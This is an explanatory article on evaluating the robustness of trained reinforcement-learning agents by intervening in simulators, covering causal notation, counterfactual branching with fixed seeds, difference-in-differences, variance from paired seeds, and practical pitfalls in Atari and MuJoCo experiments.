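# Testing trained reinforcement-learning agents by intervening in a simulator: what it can and cannot establish about robustness

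## What does it mean to intervene on a trained agent in a simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want, and training adjusts it to collect more of that reward. The environment is often a simulator, a second program that models a game, a power grid or a robot's workbench. An agent that does well in training may still do badly when conditions change. Researchers can look for such weaknesses directly in a simulator by stopping the training, changing one thing in the simulated world, and measuring how much the agent's performance changes.

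### The pick-up experiment

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, demonstrated the method in a small experiment in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021). They trained two agents to walk to a reward in a square room. Agent A trained with the reward in every part of the room, agent B with the reward only in the south. In tests where the simulator placed the reward as usual, agent B reached it 96.5% of the time. The researchers then placed the reward themselves, trying all four directions.

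| Where the researchers put the reward | Agent B's success rate | Difference from its ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| South | 98.6% | +2.1 points |
| West | 71.1% | −25.4 points |
| East | 50.7% | −45.8 points |
| North | 23.0% | −73.5 points |

Agent A scored between 98.5% and 98.8% throughout. The two agents look almost equally good on ordinary tests alone, and you could not predict the 23.0% from agent B's 96.5%.

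Delétang and colleagues tested each agent 1,000 times with the reward moved but give no confidence intervals. This matters little for the drops in success rate, the smallest of which is 25 percentage points. Even if the 1,000 runs are split across all four directions, about 250 each, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 3 points. The rise in the south, however, is too small to interpret.

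### The agent, the room and the run

The public code for these experiments, Google DeepMind's *agent_debugger*, illustrates the field's basic terms. The room is an eight-by-eight grid with a wall around the edge, leaving 36 squares to walk on. The *state* of the environment is the full description of the room at one moment, including the positions of the agent and the reward and anything else the program needs to continue from there. The *observation* is the information about the state that the agent receives. In the pick-up room, the agent's network receives the board as a grid of numbers. Another task in the same code gives the agent only a view centred on itself, so the state includes facts that are missing from the observation.

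At each step the agent takes an *action*, here one of four moves. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing actions from observations. Here the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each move, and the program then draws one move at random according to those probabilities. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it. In the pick-up task, the agent receives 1 for reaching the reward and the episode then ends, so the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the average return over many episodes equals the success rate. In a longer task, such as an Atari game, the return adds up many separate rewards, so its average can't be read as a success rate.

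Each episode has two sources of randomness. The simulator samples the starting positions of the agent and the reward, and the agent samples its moves. A computer generates these samples from a *seed*, a number that determines the whole sequence. Google DeepMind uses separate seeds for the environment and the agent. Seeds used in a test run are called evaluation seeds. Training seeds are used during training, so they help determine which agent training produces.

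Both agents in the experiment were *frozen*, meaning that their parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) stayed fixed during the test. A frozen agent can still have a memory, because some networks carry information from one step to the next. This internal state resets with each episode, so the agent may remember which way it turned a moment ago, but a hundred failures in the north will not improve its policy. If the agent kept learning during the test, its success rate in the north might well rise over the runs, and the average would then describe a series of slightly different agents.

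### What changes and what stays

The simulator in such a test is fixed, in the sense that its rules are known and stay as they are, except for the one thing that the experimenter changes. People wrote the rules of the pick-up room, and anyone can read them. Walls block the way, each move shifts the agent by one square, and reaching the reward ends the episode. Normally the program also draws the position of the reward at random. The *intervention* replaces that draw with a position of the experimenter's choosing and touches nothing else. (Experimenters can change many other things, from the floor tiles to the agent's next moves.)

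Moving the reward will also change much of what happens later in the run. The agent sees the reward in a new place, takes different steps and may wander for longer. These changes count as part of the effect because they result from the moved reward, through the simulator's ordinary rules and the agent's own policy.

Changing only one thing takes care. Google DeepMind's code contains two versions of the room. The full version can put the agent and the reward on any two different squares, which makes 1,260 possible starting layouts. The corner version starts the agent on one of nine squares in one quarter of the room and puts the reward on one of nine squares in the opposite quarter, which makes 81. Suppose an agent trained in the corner version does poorly in the full one. Both the agent and the reward now start in new places, so the experimenter cannot tell from this comparison which change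 caused the drop in score. To find out, the experimenter would have to move the reward while keeping the agent's starting square within its old quarter, and then do the reverse.

### Observing and intervening

There is a cheaper way to ask how agent B copes with a northern reward, which is to go through the records of its ordinary tests and pick out the runs in which the reward happened to lie in the north. This is observation. It estimates a conditional probability,

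P(Y = success | X = north),

the share of successes among runs in which the reward's position X was north. The experiment estimates something else,

P(Y = success | do(X = north)),

the share of successes when somebody puts the reward in the north. The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and it marks that X has its value because an experimenter set it.

The records for agent B are of little use because they contain hardly any runs of the right kind. The agent scored 96.5% overall in the ordinary tests. If those tests had spread the reward evenly over the four directions, it would have scored about 61%, the average of the four figures in the table, so the reward must nearly always have been in the south. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition never occurs, but the experimenter can create the condition in the simulator. Doing so for agent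 B gives a probability of 0.230.

Plentiful records can still mislead. Take an invented simulator that starts the agent in the northern or the southern half of a room with equal chance, and then puts the reward in the same half nine times out of ten. Let the agent reach a northern reward in 98% of runs when it starts in the north and in 40% when it starts in the south. Of the recorded runs with a northern reward, 90% began in the north, and so

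P(success | X = north) = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.922.

An experimenter who puts the reward in the north wherever the agent starts will find

P(success | do(X = north)) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.69.

The agent and the room are the same in both calculations. The recorded figure is higher because in the records a northern reward usually comes with a short walk, and the intervention removes that association. If the simulator had drawn the agent's and the reward's positions independently, there would have been no association and the two figures would agree. In the full version of DeepMind's room, the positions are very nearly independent, because the only restriction is that agent and reward cannot share a square.

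Someone running a simulator can always intervene, but someone watching an agent at work in the world often cannot. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, base their test protocol on this difference. They recommend measuring the causal effect of a change in conditions if the experimenter controls when it happens, and hold that otherwise an observational study is the best one can do without further assumptions.

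### Distribution shift

The change Fujimoto and colleagues have in mind is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. A distribution here is a list of possible situations and how often each comes up. In agent B's training distribution, a northern reward had a frequency of zero. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually worry that a shift will lower expected return, the average return over many episodes. Fujimoto and colleagues treat such a fall as a symptom of overfitting, which means the agent has fitted itself too closely to its training environment.

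Distribution shift and intervention are distinct, although experimenters often use interventions to produce shifts. Putting the reward in the north was the same intervention for both agents, but it was a distribution shift only for agent B, because agent A had trained with northern rewards. Putting it in the south was also an intervention, but a shift for neither agent. Shifts can also occur without an experimenter. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that did as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. Nobody had set the lighting in the clinics to test the model.

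### Robust to what, and by what measure?

Agent A looks robust and agent B does not, but it takes more than that to make a claim someone could check. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is a relation between several things, although everyday speech treats it as a property of one. Their definition names a target, which is the quantity that ought to stay stable, and a modifier, which is the thing that changes. It also needs a domain, the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, the amount of movement in the target that is still acceptable. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

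d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d is some way of measuring the distance between the target as it ordinarily is and the target under the intervention.

For the pick-up room, let T be the success rate, M the position of the reward, and d the plain difference between two success rates. Whether agent B counts as robust then depends on the domain and the tolerance, even when the runs are the same. With a tolerance of five percentage points, agent B is robust over a domain that contains only the south. If the domain also includes the west, the tolerance must be at least 25.4 points for agent B to pass. With all four directions, it would have to be 73.5 points, which no user would accept. Agent A passes over all four directions with a tolerance of one point.

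A claim of robustness should therefore name the agent, the set of changes, the measure of performance, and how much loss is acceptable. Agent B is robust in the south but not in the north, so "agent B is robust" is ambiguous unless the set of changes is specified. The choice of measure can matter just as much. If an agent still finds a moved reward but takes twice as many steps, its success rate is unchanged even though it is slower. The acceptable loss depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

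The definition of robustness covers every change in the domain, including those that nobody has tried, so a finite set of runs can refute a claim of robustness more easily than it can prove one. Freiesleben and Grote point out that if no change to the modifier could ever affect the target, the modifier is not a cause of the target and robustness is trivial. For example, if the experimenter repaints a wall that the agent never sees, every agent would pass the test, so passing would show nothing about the agent.

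### Changing the test and changing the training

Researchers also use the word "intervention" for changes made during training. In *domain randomisation*, developers vary the environment at random while the agent is learning, hoping that an agent trained on many versions of a task will cope with more of them later. Agent A's training, with the reward all over the room, is a very simple example. Such variation affects the agent's parameters and so produces a different agent, as do the causal training methods that some researchers use. An intervention after training leaves the parameters alone and measures the existing agent. Fujimoto and colleagues compare their tests to car crash tests, which also examine a finished product.

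*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains both kinds of change. In its simulated task, a robot pushes an object. One agent trained with interventions on the environment and another without them, and both then took the same tests in CausalWorld, a benchmark for robotic manipulation. The agent trained with interventions generalised better, although the interventions made the training tasks harder and sometimes impossible. All the agents in the study, including those that used causal methods, did better on tests with settings from the range used in training than on tests with settings from a second range. The interventions during training partly account for the difference between the agents, which the shared tests measured.

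The pick-up experiment allows two comparisons. Agent B's fall from 96.5% to 23.0% shows the effect of moving the reward on a single frozen agent. The gap in the north between agent A's score of about 98.5% and agent B's 23.0% is a difference between two agents, and it bears on how to train them. Freiesleben and Grote similarly distinguish testing robustness from improving it, using the example of a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. Running the model on images from other X-ray machines tests its robustness. If it fails, the developers may train a new model on images with altered backgrounds, but they then need to test that model too, because the earlier results apply only to the old one.

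## How does a simulator show what would have happened without the change?

In the pick-up experiment, agent B sometimes missed the reward even in its ordinary tests, so a few of its failures with a northern reward might have happened anyway. To attribute a particular failure to the reward's position, an experimenter has to know how the same run would have ended with the reward in its usual place. Outside a simulator, nobody can observe this, because the run has already happened with the reward in the north.

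### The missing outcome

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its name. He considers a unit u, which could be a person, a household or a piece of laboratory equipment, and two things that might happen to it, a treatment t and a control c. The unit has two potential responses. Y_t(u) is the value an observer would measure after the treatment, and Y_c(u) the value after the control. The causal effect of the treatment on this unit is the difference

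Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Only one of the two things can happen to the unit, so nobody observes both values. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. The score the same child would have got after the standard programme remains unknown.

Holland describes two ways round the problem. The statistical solution estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. Researchers assign many units to treatment or control at random, and the difference between the two group averages estimates the average causal effect. Medical trials work this way, and the method would work for simulated agents too. However, the average does not show how individual runs were affected. Suppose an agent reaches the reward in half of its ordinary runs and also in half of its runs with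 the reward moved. The average effect is zero, but two separate batches of runs cannot show whether moving the reward made no difference to any run or turned every success into a failure and every failure into a success.

The scientific solution keeps the single unit but assumes that some things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on believes that the light would have stayed off otherwise. This belief rests on two assumptions, which Holland calls temporal stability (the response does not depend on when the test takes place) and causal transience (an earlier test has no lasting effect on the unit). A scientist can instead use two units and assume they are identical in every relevant way. Careful work can make such assumptions plausible, but Holland holds that it can never make them certain.

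### Rewinding and branching

A simulator comes close to meeting Holland's assumptions by construction. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, the DeepMind paper with the pick-up experiment, describes the agent and its environment with four equations:

w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)

o_t = O(w_t, ω)

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)

a_t = A(m_t, ω)

Here t is the step of the run, w the state of the world, o the observation, m the agent's memory, a its action and ω the random seed. The capital letters stand for functions, implemented as program code. The world's new state follows from its old state, the agent's last action and the seed. The agent's memory follows from its previous memory and the new observation, and its action follows from its memory. Chance enters only through ω, so anyone who knows the seed and the starting point can recompute the whole run.

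Equations of this kind form a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the functions and leaves the noise and the other functions unchanged. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove that any partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which the agent sees only part of the state, can be written in this form. Each random event gets its own independent noise variable. The formulation is still used, for example in *Look Back* (2026), for models that turn a recorded outcome into the one a different action would have produced under the same noise.

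To find the missing outcome of a run, the experimenter runs the agent as usual, storing the seed and the states, then rewinds to some step, changes one thing there, and runs the program forward again with the same ω. The new run, called a branch, is identical to the old one up to the change, and every later difference follows from the change. In the pick-up room, the experimenter could take an ordinary run with a southern reward, return to its first step, move the reward to the north, and restart with the agent on the same square as before. Changing ω would not give a branch of the old run, because a new seed produces a new run.

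The unit is one frozen agent with one seed and one starting state, and the experimenter observes its response both with and without the change. Restoring the stored state removes every trace of the first run, so the first run cannot affect the second (causal transience). Temporal stability holds as long as the code gives the same output regardless of when it runs. The experimenter can check this by running the control twice, although some hardware does not repeat calculations exactly.

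An analyst without access to the simulator or the agent has to infer the counterfactual. Buesing and colleagues set out the usual procedure, in which the analyst infers from the record what the noise must have been, changes the equation in question, and recomputes the outcome with the inferred noise. A stored seed makes the first step unnecessary. The DeepMind researchers tried a version of the harder problem, with an unknown agent that had picked up a red reward in one of two rooms, each holding a red and a green reward. They asked what it would have picked up if the gate to the other room had opened instead. They trained two reference agents, one rewarded for red and one for green, and assumed that the unknown agent was of one type or the other. Their model gave a probability of 0.992 that it would have picked red again. This figure depends on the assumed population of agents. With access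 to the simulator and the agent, they could have reset the episode, opened the other gate, and observed the answer without that assumption.

### A protocol for trained agents

Fujimoto and colleagues based a test protocol on the same idea in a 2023 workshop paper. They cite Holland's problem and argue that simulated agents permit assumptions that would be too strong for people or animals. Their unit is a long run of many episodes, with the change introduced partway through.

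1. Freeze the trained agent and choose a set of random seeds. The default is ten.
2. For each seed, run the agent in its ordinary environment for the full number of episodes. These runs are the control group.
3. Run the agent again on the same seeds, and introduce the distribution shift at episode T. These runs are the treated group. In the published experiments T is the halfway point.
4. Record the return in every episode and average it over the seeds, which gives each group one score X(t) per episode t.
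5. Draw three plots. The first shows the raw scores of both groups, the second the difference between them at each episode (the pointwise effect), and the third the running total of those differences since T (the cumulative effect).

The plots show performance over time because a single average can hide a decline. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary agents that all average 10 while conditions slowly worsen. One holds steady, but another starts highest and ends lowest.

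If an agent loses 20 points in every episode after T, the pointwise plot drops to −20 and stays there, while the cumulative plot falls in a straight line and reaches −1,000 after 50 episodes. Because the cumulative loss grows with the length of the test, two cumulative figures are comparable only if they cover the same number of episodes.

### From two differences to one

To estimate the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues use *difference-in-differences*, a method that economists often apply when they cannot randomise. It compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. With G = 1 for the treated group and G = 0 for the control group,

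The difference-in-differences (DiD) is the change in the mean of X from before time T to after it in group G = 1, minus the same change in group G = 0: DiD = {E[X(t > T) | G = 1] − E[X(t < T) | G = 1]} − {E[X(t > T) | G = 0] − E[X(t < T) | G = 0]}.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the treatment. This assumption is often the weak point in economic data, because the gap between two regions or two groups of workers may change for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

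Fujimoto and colleagues replace it with what they call the fixed-seed assumption, for a deterministic environment and a fixed set of seeds. It has two parts. Before T, the two groups have the same expected performance:

E[X(t < T) | G = 1] = E[X(t < T) | G = 0].

And at every episode the control group performs as the treated group would have performed without the shift:

E[X(t) | G = 0] = E[X_{U=0}(t) | G = 1],

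where U = 0 means no exposure to the shift. The first part makes the two pre-T terms in the formula equal. One enters with a minus sign and the other with a plus sign, so they cancel, and

DiD = E[X(t > T) | G = 1] − E[X(t > T) | G = 0].

The second part then allows us to swap the control group's average for the treated group's own counterfactual average:

DiD = E[X(t > T) | G = 1] − E[X_{U=0}(t > T) | G = 1].

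If the runs with and without the shift are identical before T, difference-in-differences reduces to the average score after T with the shift minus the average score after T without it, so it adds nothing to a paired comparison. The episodes before T are still a useful check, because any gap between the groups there means that the seeds did not make the runs identical.

An example with invented scores shows when the second subtraction does matter. Suppose each seed fixes the map for the whole run, so some runs are easier than others throughout. The treated group uses seeds 1 to 3. We can compare it with control runs on the same seeds or on seeds 4 to 6, which happen to have easier maps.

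| Group | Average before T | Average after T | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, seeds 1–3 | 100 | 74 | −26 |
| Control, seeds 1–3 | 100 | 102 | +2 |
| Control, seeds 4–6 | 110 | 113 | +3 |

With shared seeds, the difference after T is 74 − 102 = −28, and difference-in-differences also gives −26 − 2 = −28. With separate seeds, the difference after T is 74 − 113 = −39, but ten of those points were there before the change because the control runs had easier maps. Difference-in-differences removes those ten points and gives −26 − 3 = −29. This is still off by one point because the trends were not quite parallel. Without the change, scores rose by three points on the second set of maps and by two on the first.

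If every episode instead used a new random map, no run would have a lasting advantage. If the runs also used separate seeds, subtracting their pre-T averages would only add noise to the estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues also assume that a trained agent's scores are flat over time when nothing changes. Researchers need this assumption when they judge an agent against its own past, but not when they compare it with a control run, which would show the same drift. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, compared 21 agents with their own past. The agents were trained to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In 168 trials, the researchers disturbed the robot or its surroundings from episode 15 onwards, and raised an alarm when a measure moved more than three standard deviations from its level before the change. An alarm based on reward alone went off in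 44.0% of trials. They wanted to monitor agents already in use, where no control run exists. In a simulator, a control run on the same seed can reveal smaller losses, because much of the ordinary variation occurs in both runs and cancels out.

### How much does sharing seeds help?

Suppose that an agent's average score over a test run varies from seed to seed with standard deviation σ, equally with and without the change, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores on the same seed. The difference D between the two scores then has variance

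Var(D) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of σ = 10, scores with and without the change have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 when they share a seed, and the experimenter runs ten seeds. The variance of the difference D is then 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20, and the standard error of the average difference is √(20/10), about 1.4. If the two groups use separate seeds, ρ is zero, the variance is 200 and the standard error is √(200/10), about 4.5. A true loss of four points would be nearly three standard errors with shared seeds and less than one with separate seeds. An experimenter using separate seeds would need 100 per group to match the precision of ten shared seeds.

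Runs that share a random seed can have highly correlated outcomes. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared two versions of a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, on 22 shared seeds. The correlations between the versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the simulated government's objective. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma analysed the runs as pairs, but widened to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when the same 44 runs were treated as independent. The seeds also controlled the training of each policy, so these correlations may not carry over to a single frozen agent. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and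 colleagues, 2024) found that matching the random numbers in disease simulations reduced the number of runs needed for a given standard error, in some applications more than tenfold.

Pairing removes only the variation that the two runs share. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) quantifies this for language-model agents that use software tools in a simulated office where the tools sometimes fail. It splits the variance of the reward into a part due to the schedule of failures and a remainder, which includes the agent's own random choices. Two runs with the same schedule but independent choices differ only through the remainder, so if the schedule accounts for 30% of the variance, pairing on it cuts the variance of the difference by 30%. Using the same agent seed in both runs may reduce that variance further, at least while the runs still resemble each other.

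Sharma notes that pairing is worse than using separate seeds when the correlation is negative. With ρ = −0.5 in the example above, the standard error would be about 5.5. A very strong change can also cancel the benefit of pairing. If an attack drives the agent to the lowest possible score on every seed, the treated scores no longer vary, so they cannot correlate with the control scores, and all the noise in the difference comes from the control runs.

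Two runs with the same seed can still receive different random numbers for the same event. Each request to the random-number generator takes the next number in the seed's sequence. Suppose the simulator and the agent share one generator, and the agent needs 10 steps to reach the reward in the control run but 30 in the treated run. The next episode then begins at a different point in the sequence in each run, so the starting positions differ. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate generators for agent and environment for this kind of reason. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event that needs it, such as "starting position, episode 12". An event that occurs in both runs then receives the same number in both, whatever happened earlier. Without this matching, the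 average effect over many seeds is still a valid estimate, but it is less precise, and a single pair of runs is weaker evidence of what the change did in that particular run.

### Early results from games and a power grid

Fujimoto and colleagues tried the protocol on agents that play Atari video games. The agents came from a public collection and had been trained with two common algorithms, A2C and PPO. Each agent played 100 games of each of nine titles, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, on ten seeds. From the 50th game on, an attacker altered the images the agent received.

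The attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the network away from its preferred action, then shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε, in that direction. In the four equations, this replaces the observation function O and leaves W, the rules of the game, unchanged.

Performance generally fell as ε rose, and it departed clearly from the control runs once ε reached 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is half the full range, which is a large change. After the change, the PPO agents generally did as badly as the A2C agents or worse, and in Qbert and Space Invaders their performance fell much more under the strongest attacks. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the A2C agent's cumulative returns did not fall and may have risen slightly, which Fujimoto and colleagues call a strange finding. One possible explanation is that these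 agents made little use of the image, so altering it had little effect on their returns.

The second experiment used PowerGridworld, a simulation of electrical power systems. Five PPO agents managed buildings on a common grid and shared a penalty whenever the voltage left its permitted range. Halfway through, the researchers replaced one, two or three of them with agents from another group of five, which had trained separately and reached a similar score. Replacing one or two made little difference, but replacing three caused the score to fall dramatically. The replacements did well with their original partners, so the cause was probably a poor fit between the two groups rather than a lack of skill. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one lowered the score more than replacing three with trained agents from the other group.

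Fujimoto and colleagues present these early results as plots with verbal comparisons rather than as a table of estimated effects, and they use one trained agent to represent each algorithm in each game. Within those limits, the control runs make it reasonable to attribute the falls after T to the attacks and the replacements.

### When nobody controls the change

For shifts that the experimenter cannot time, Fujimoto and colleagues offer a fallback. They record the agent's scores while shifts come and go, fit a trend, and extend it 100 episodes into the future. The trend model is Holt's damped method, which forecasts the score h episodes ahead as

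ŷ_{t+h} = ℓ_t + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) b_t.

Here ℓ_t is the current level, b_t is the current slope, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the slope fade. If the level is 100, the slope is −2 per episode and φ is 0.9, the forecast flattens out at 82. The forecast has a 99% prediction interval, a range that should contain 99% of future scores if the model is right. The interval is 99% rather than the usual 95% because intervals from this method tend to be too narrow. One agent counts as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two intervals do not overlap.

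This method supports weaker claims than the controlled test. It has no run without the shifts, so a falling trend could have some other cause, and the size of the shifts' effect remains unknown. The forecast also depends on the model's damping, which assumes that the decline will level off. If the agent instead keeps losing two points per episode, its score will be far below the forecast of 82 after 100 episodes. The method can still help someone choose between two agents that will face similar conditions.

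In the Atari games, Fujimoto and colleagues imitated this situation by attacking images at random moments. PPO's forecasts were now generally higher than A2C's, although the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong.

### Loss and level

A2C looked better under constant attack and PPO under occasional attack. This may be partly because the two halves of the protocol measure different things. The fallback compares the scores the agents are likely to reach, while the controlled test ranks the agents by cumulative effect, so the one that loses less in total ranks higher.

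Suppose one agent scores 400 in ordinary conditions and 150 under attack, and another scores 200 and 120. Over 50 episodes the first loses 12,500 points and the second 4,000, so the rule ranks the second higher, even though the first scores 30 more points per episode under attack. The second agent does keep a larger share of its ordinary score, 60% against 37.5%, which could justify this ranking, but the rule does not track shares either. It ranks an agent that falls from 120 to 40 above one that falls from 400 to 300, although the former keeps only a third of its score and the latter keeps three quarters. An agent that always scores zero would rank above all of these because it loses no points.

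The problem is worst when the attack is strong. If the attack reduces every agent's score to the same minimum, each agent's loss is its ordinary score minus that minimum, so the rule ranks the agents in reverse order of skill.

This matters for A2C and PPO because PPO scores higher in all of the Atari games when there is no attack, according to the published scores that Fujimoto and colleagues report for these agents. PPO therefore had more points to lose, and some of its larger losses in Qbert and Space Invaders under the strongest attacks may reflect only its higher starting score. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that A2C is more robust than PPO against constant attacks. Their cumulative plots support this if robustness means losing fewer points, but do not establish that A2C scores more under attack or keeps a larger share of its ordinary score.

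A2C may still have the higher score under constant attack in some games. Suppose an attack lowers the PPO agent's score from 400 to 50 and the A2C agent's from 200 to 120. A2C then loses less and also scores higher during an attack. If attacks hit only a share p of the episodes, PPO averages 400 − 350p and A2C averages 200 − 80p, so PPO stays ahead until p reaches about 0.74. These invented numbers would produce the pattern that Fujimoto and colleagues found, with A2C better under constant attack and PPO better under occasional attack. The earlier pair, 400 to 150 and 200 to 120, would also produce it, but there PPO has the higher score throughout and A2C does better only because the controlled test measures losses. Comparing the average scores after T with the control scores, game by game, would distinguish the two cases.

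## What must hold for the difference to be the effect of the change?

The difference between the treated and control scores is the effect of the change only if nothing else made the runs differ. The agent, the saved state, the computer's arithmetic and the change itself can all break this condition, usually without an error message. These faults can make a robust agent look fragile or a fragile one look robust.

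### The agent stays the same

A frozen agent's parameters do not change, but other numbers it uses may. Many training programs rescale each observation using a running average of past observations. If this average keeps updating during the test, the network will receive different inputs for the same room, and its behaviour will drift. The drift will usually differ between the control run and the treated run, because the change alters the observations that enter the average. An experimenter can detect such updates by saving a copy of every number the agent uses, then comparing the copy with the agent after the test.

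If the agent has a memory, the experimenter must rewind that memory along with the environment. The simulator in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* does this by storing the agent's memory as part of the state. Suppose an experimenter rewinds only the room from step 20 to step 5, then moves the reward to the east side. The agent is back where it was at step 5, but it still remembers searching the east side. If it skips that side and misses the reward, the failure will look like an effect of moving the reward.

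Part of the agent's memory may be stored outside the network. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together so they can see movement, and separate code stores those frames. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the manual for the emulator most researchers use, many Atari games draw some objects only on alternating frames. If a restored run starts with an empty or misaligned set of frames, an enemy may be missing from the agent's first observation.

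### The saved state is complete

MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter in the manual of a physics simulator often used for robots, shows that a state can contain more than positions and velocities. It may include the activation levels of motors or muscles, delayed sensor readings, a clock, and forces the user has applied. The complete state also includes the accelerations from the previous step, which MuJoCo uses as its first guess when it calculates contact forces by successive approximation (a warm start).

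Restoring a run without the warm start barely changes any one step. But in many physical systems small differences grow exponentially, so the restored run soon diverges from the original. If a difference of one part in 10^15 doubles every 20 steps, it will be as large as the quantity itself after about 1,000 steps.

MuJoCo can also put resting objects to sleep, meaning it stops calculating their motion until something disturbs them. The usual save functions do not record which objects are asleep, and loading a saved state wakes the objects. Only a copy of the simulator's entire working data fully restores such a run.

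A program may have several random-number generators, so some are easy to forget. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, which connects Atari games to learning programs, derives two seeds from the one the user supplies, one for the emulator and one for random variation in how many frames each action lasts. PyTorch's *GlobalRNGState*, a tool in a neural-network library, saves the states of the random-number generators in Python, in the numerical library NumPy, and in PyTorch itself on both the main processor and the accelerator. If an experimenter restores the game but not its generators, the run continues from the right position with new random draws, so it is no longer a branch of the old one.

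### The same run comes out the same way twice

A complete saved state is no use unless the computer repeats its calculations exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. On a machine that rounds to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

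A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and with some fast algorithms the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The network's outputs may then differ in their last digits. This usually doesn't matter, but when two moves are almost equally good, it can change the agent's choice and so the rest of the run. Fujimoto and colleagues note that identical seeds may not give identical results on a GPU, partly because different hardware may select different algorithms. They followed PyTorch's advice for controlling this. For a small network, running the agent on an ordinary processor is often simpler, though it may be slower.

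Researchers deliberately added another source of variation to Atari games. In each frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with a default probability of 0.25 and ignores the agent's new choice. This is meant to favour agents that respond to the game over agents that have found one successful sequence of moves. The Farama Foundation explains that 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay in the controls.

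These repeated actions are random but reproducible, because they come from a seeded generator. If the experimenter restores the generator to the same state before each run, actions will repeat on the same frames in both. Otherwise, an agent may lose a ball in the treated run because the emulator repeated its previous action instead of the one it chose, and an experimenter who compared only that pair of runs would attribute the loss to the change.

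The control and treated runs should also use the same software version. The Farama Foundation recommends the newest version of its MuJoCo tasks but maintains an older one for reproducibility. A control run from last year is therefore a poor comparison for a treated run on a newly updated machine.

### The change alters only what it names

An experimenter who has the simulator's source code can change the line that sets the reward's position. This is not possible for commercial Atari games, because their code is not public. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. HackAtari makes the alterations by overwriting numbers in the game's memory while it runs.

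One of these versions changes the opponent in Pong, which normally follows the ball up and down. The program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. When the ball is moving towards the agent, the program writes the opponent's previous height back into memory, so the opponent stands still.

Such edits can have side effects. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) point out in *TOYBOX* that researchers have to reverse engineer what each memory location does. The whole memory holds only 1,024 bits, so a game may use one location for several purposes. An edit meant to move an enemy might also change a timer or a sound.

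Sometimes the intended change consists of several changes. In HackAtari's version of Bank Heist, police cars constantly chase the player, and robbing a bank earns a larger reward. A fall in the score could understate the harm done by the police cars, because the larger reward pushes the score up. Separating the two effects would require a version of the game for each change.

A change can also do less than its name suggests. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in Amidar, a maze game in which enemies appear to follow fixed loops stored in a table. If an experimenter moves an enemy next to the player, the enemy jumps back to the next position in the table one step later. The score would hardly change, and the agent would seem to cope well with nearby enemies even though one had been nearby for only a single step. Tosch and colleagues rebuilt the game with other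 movement rules, under which an enemy's next position depends on its current one.

MuJoCo has similar problems. Objects that are asleep on the floor stay there if a user reverses gravity. Editing the stored scale of a mesh, the surface that defines an object's shape, does not resize the object. After changing a body's mass, the user must call a function that updates the quantities calculated from it, or the physics may change in unexpected ways.

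Moving an object can also create a state that the simulator's rules would never produce. If an experimenter places a box partly inside a table, for example, the simulator may push the two apart with great force, and the agent then has to respond to a box flying away from the table. If the simulated values become invalid or too large, MuJoCo automatically resets the simulation, and the treated run continues from the starting position as if the box had never moved. The experimenter can detect the reset because the simulated clock returns to zero.

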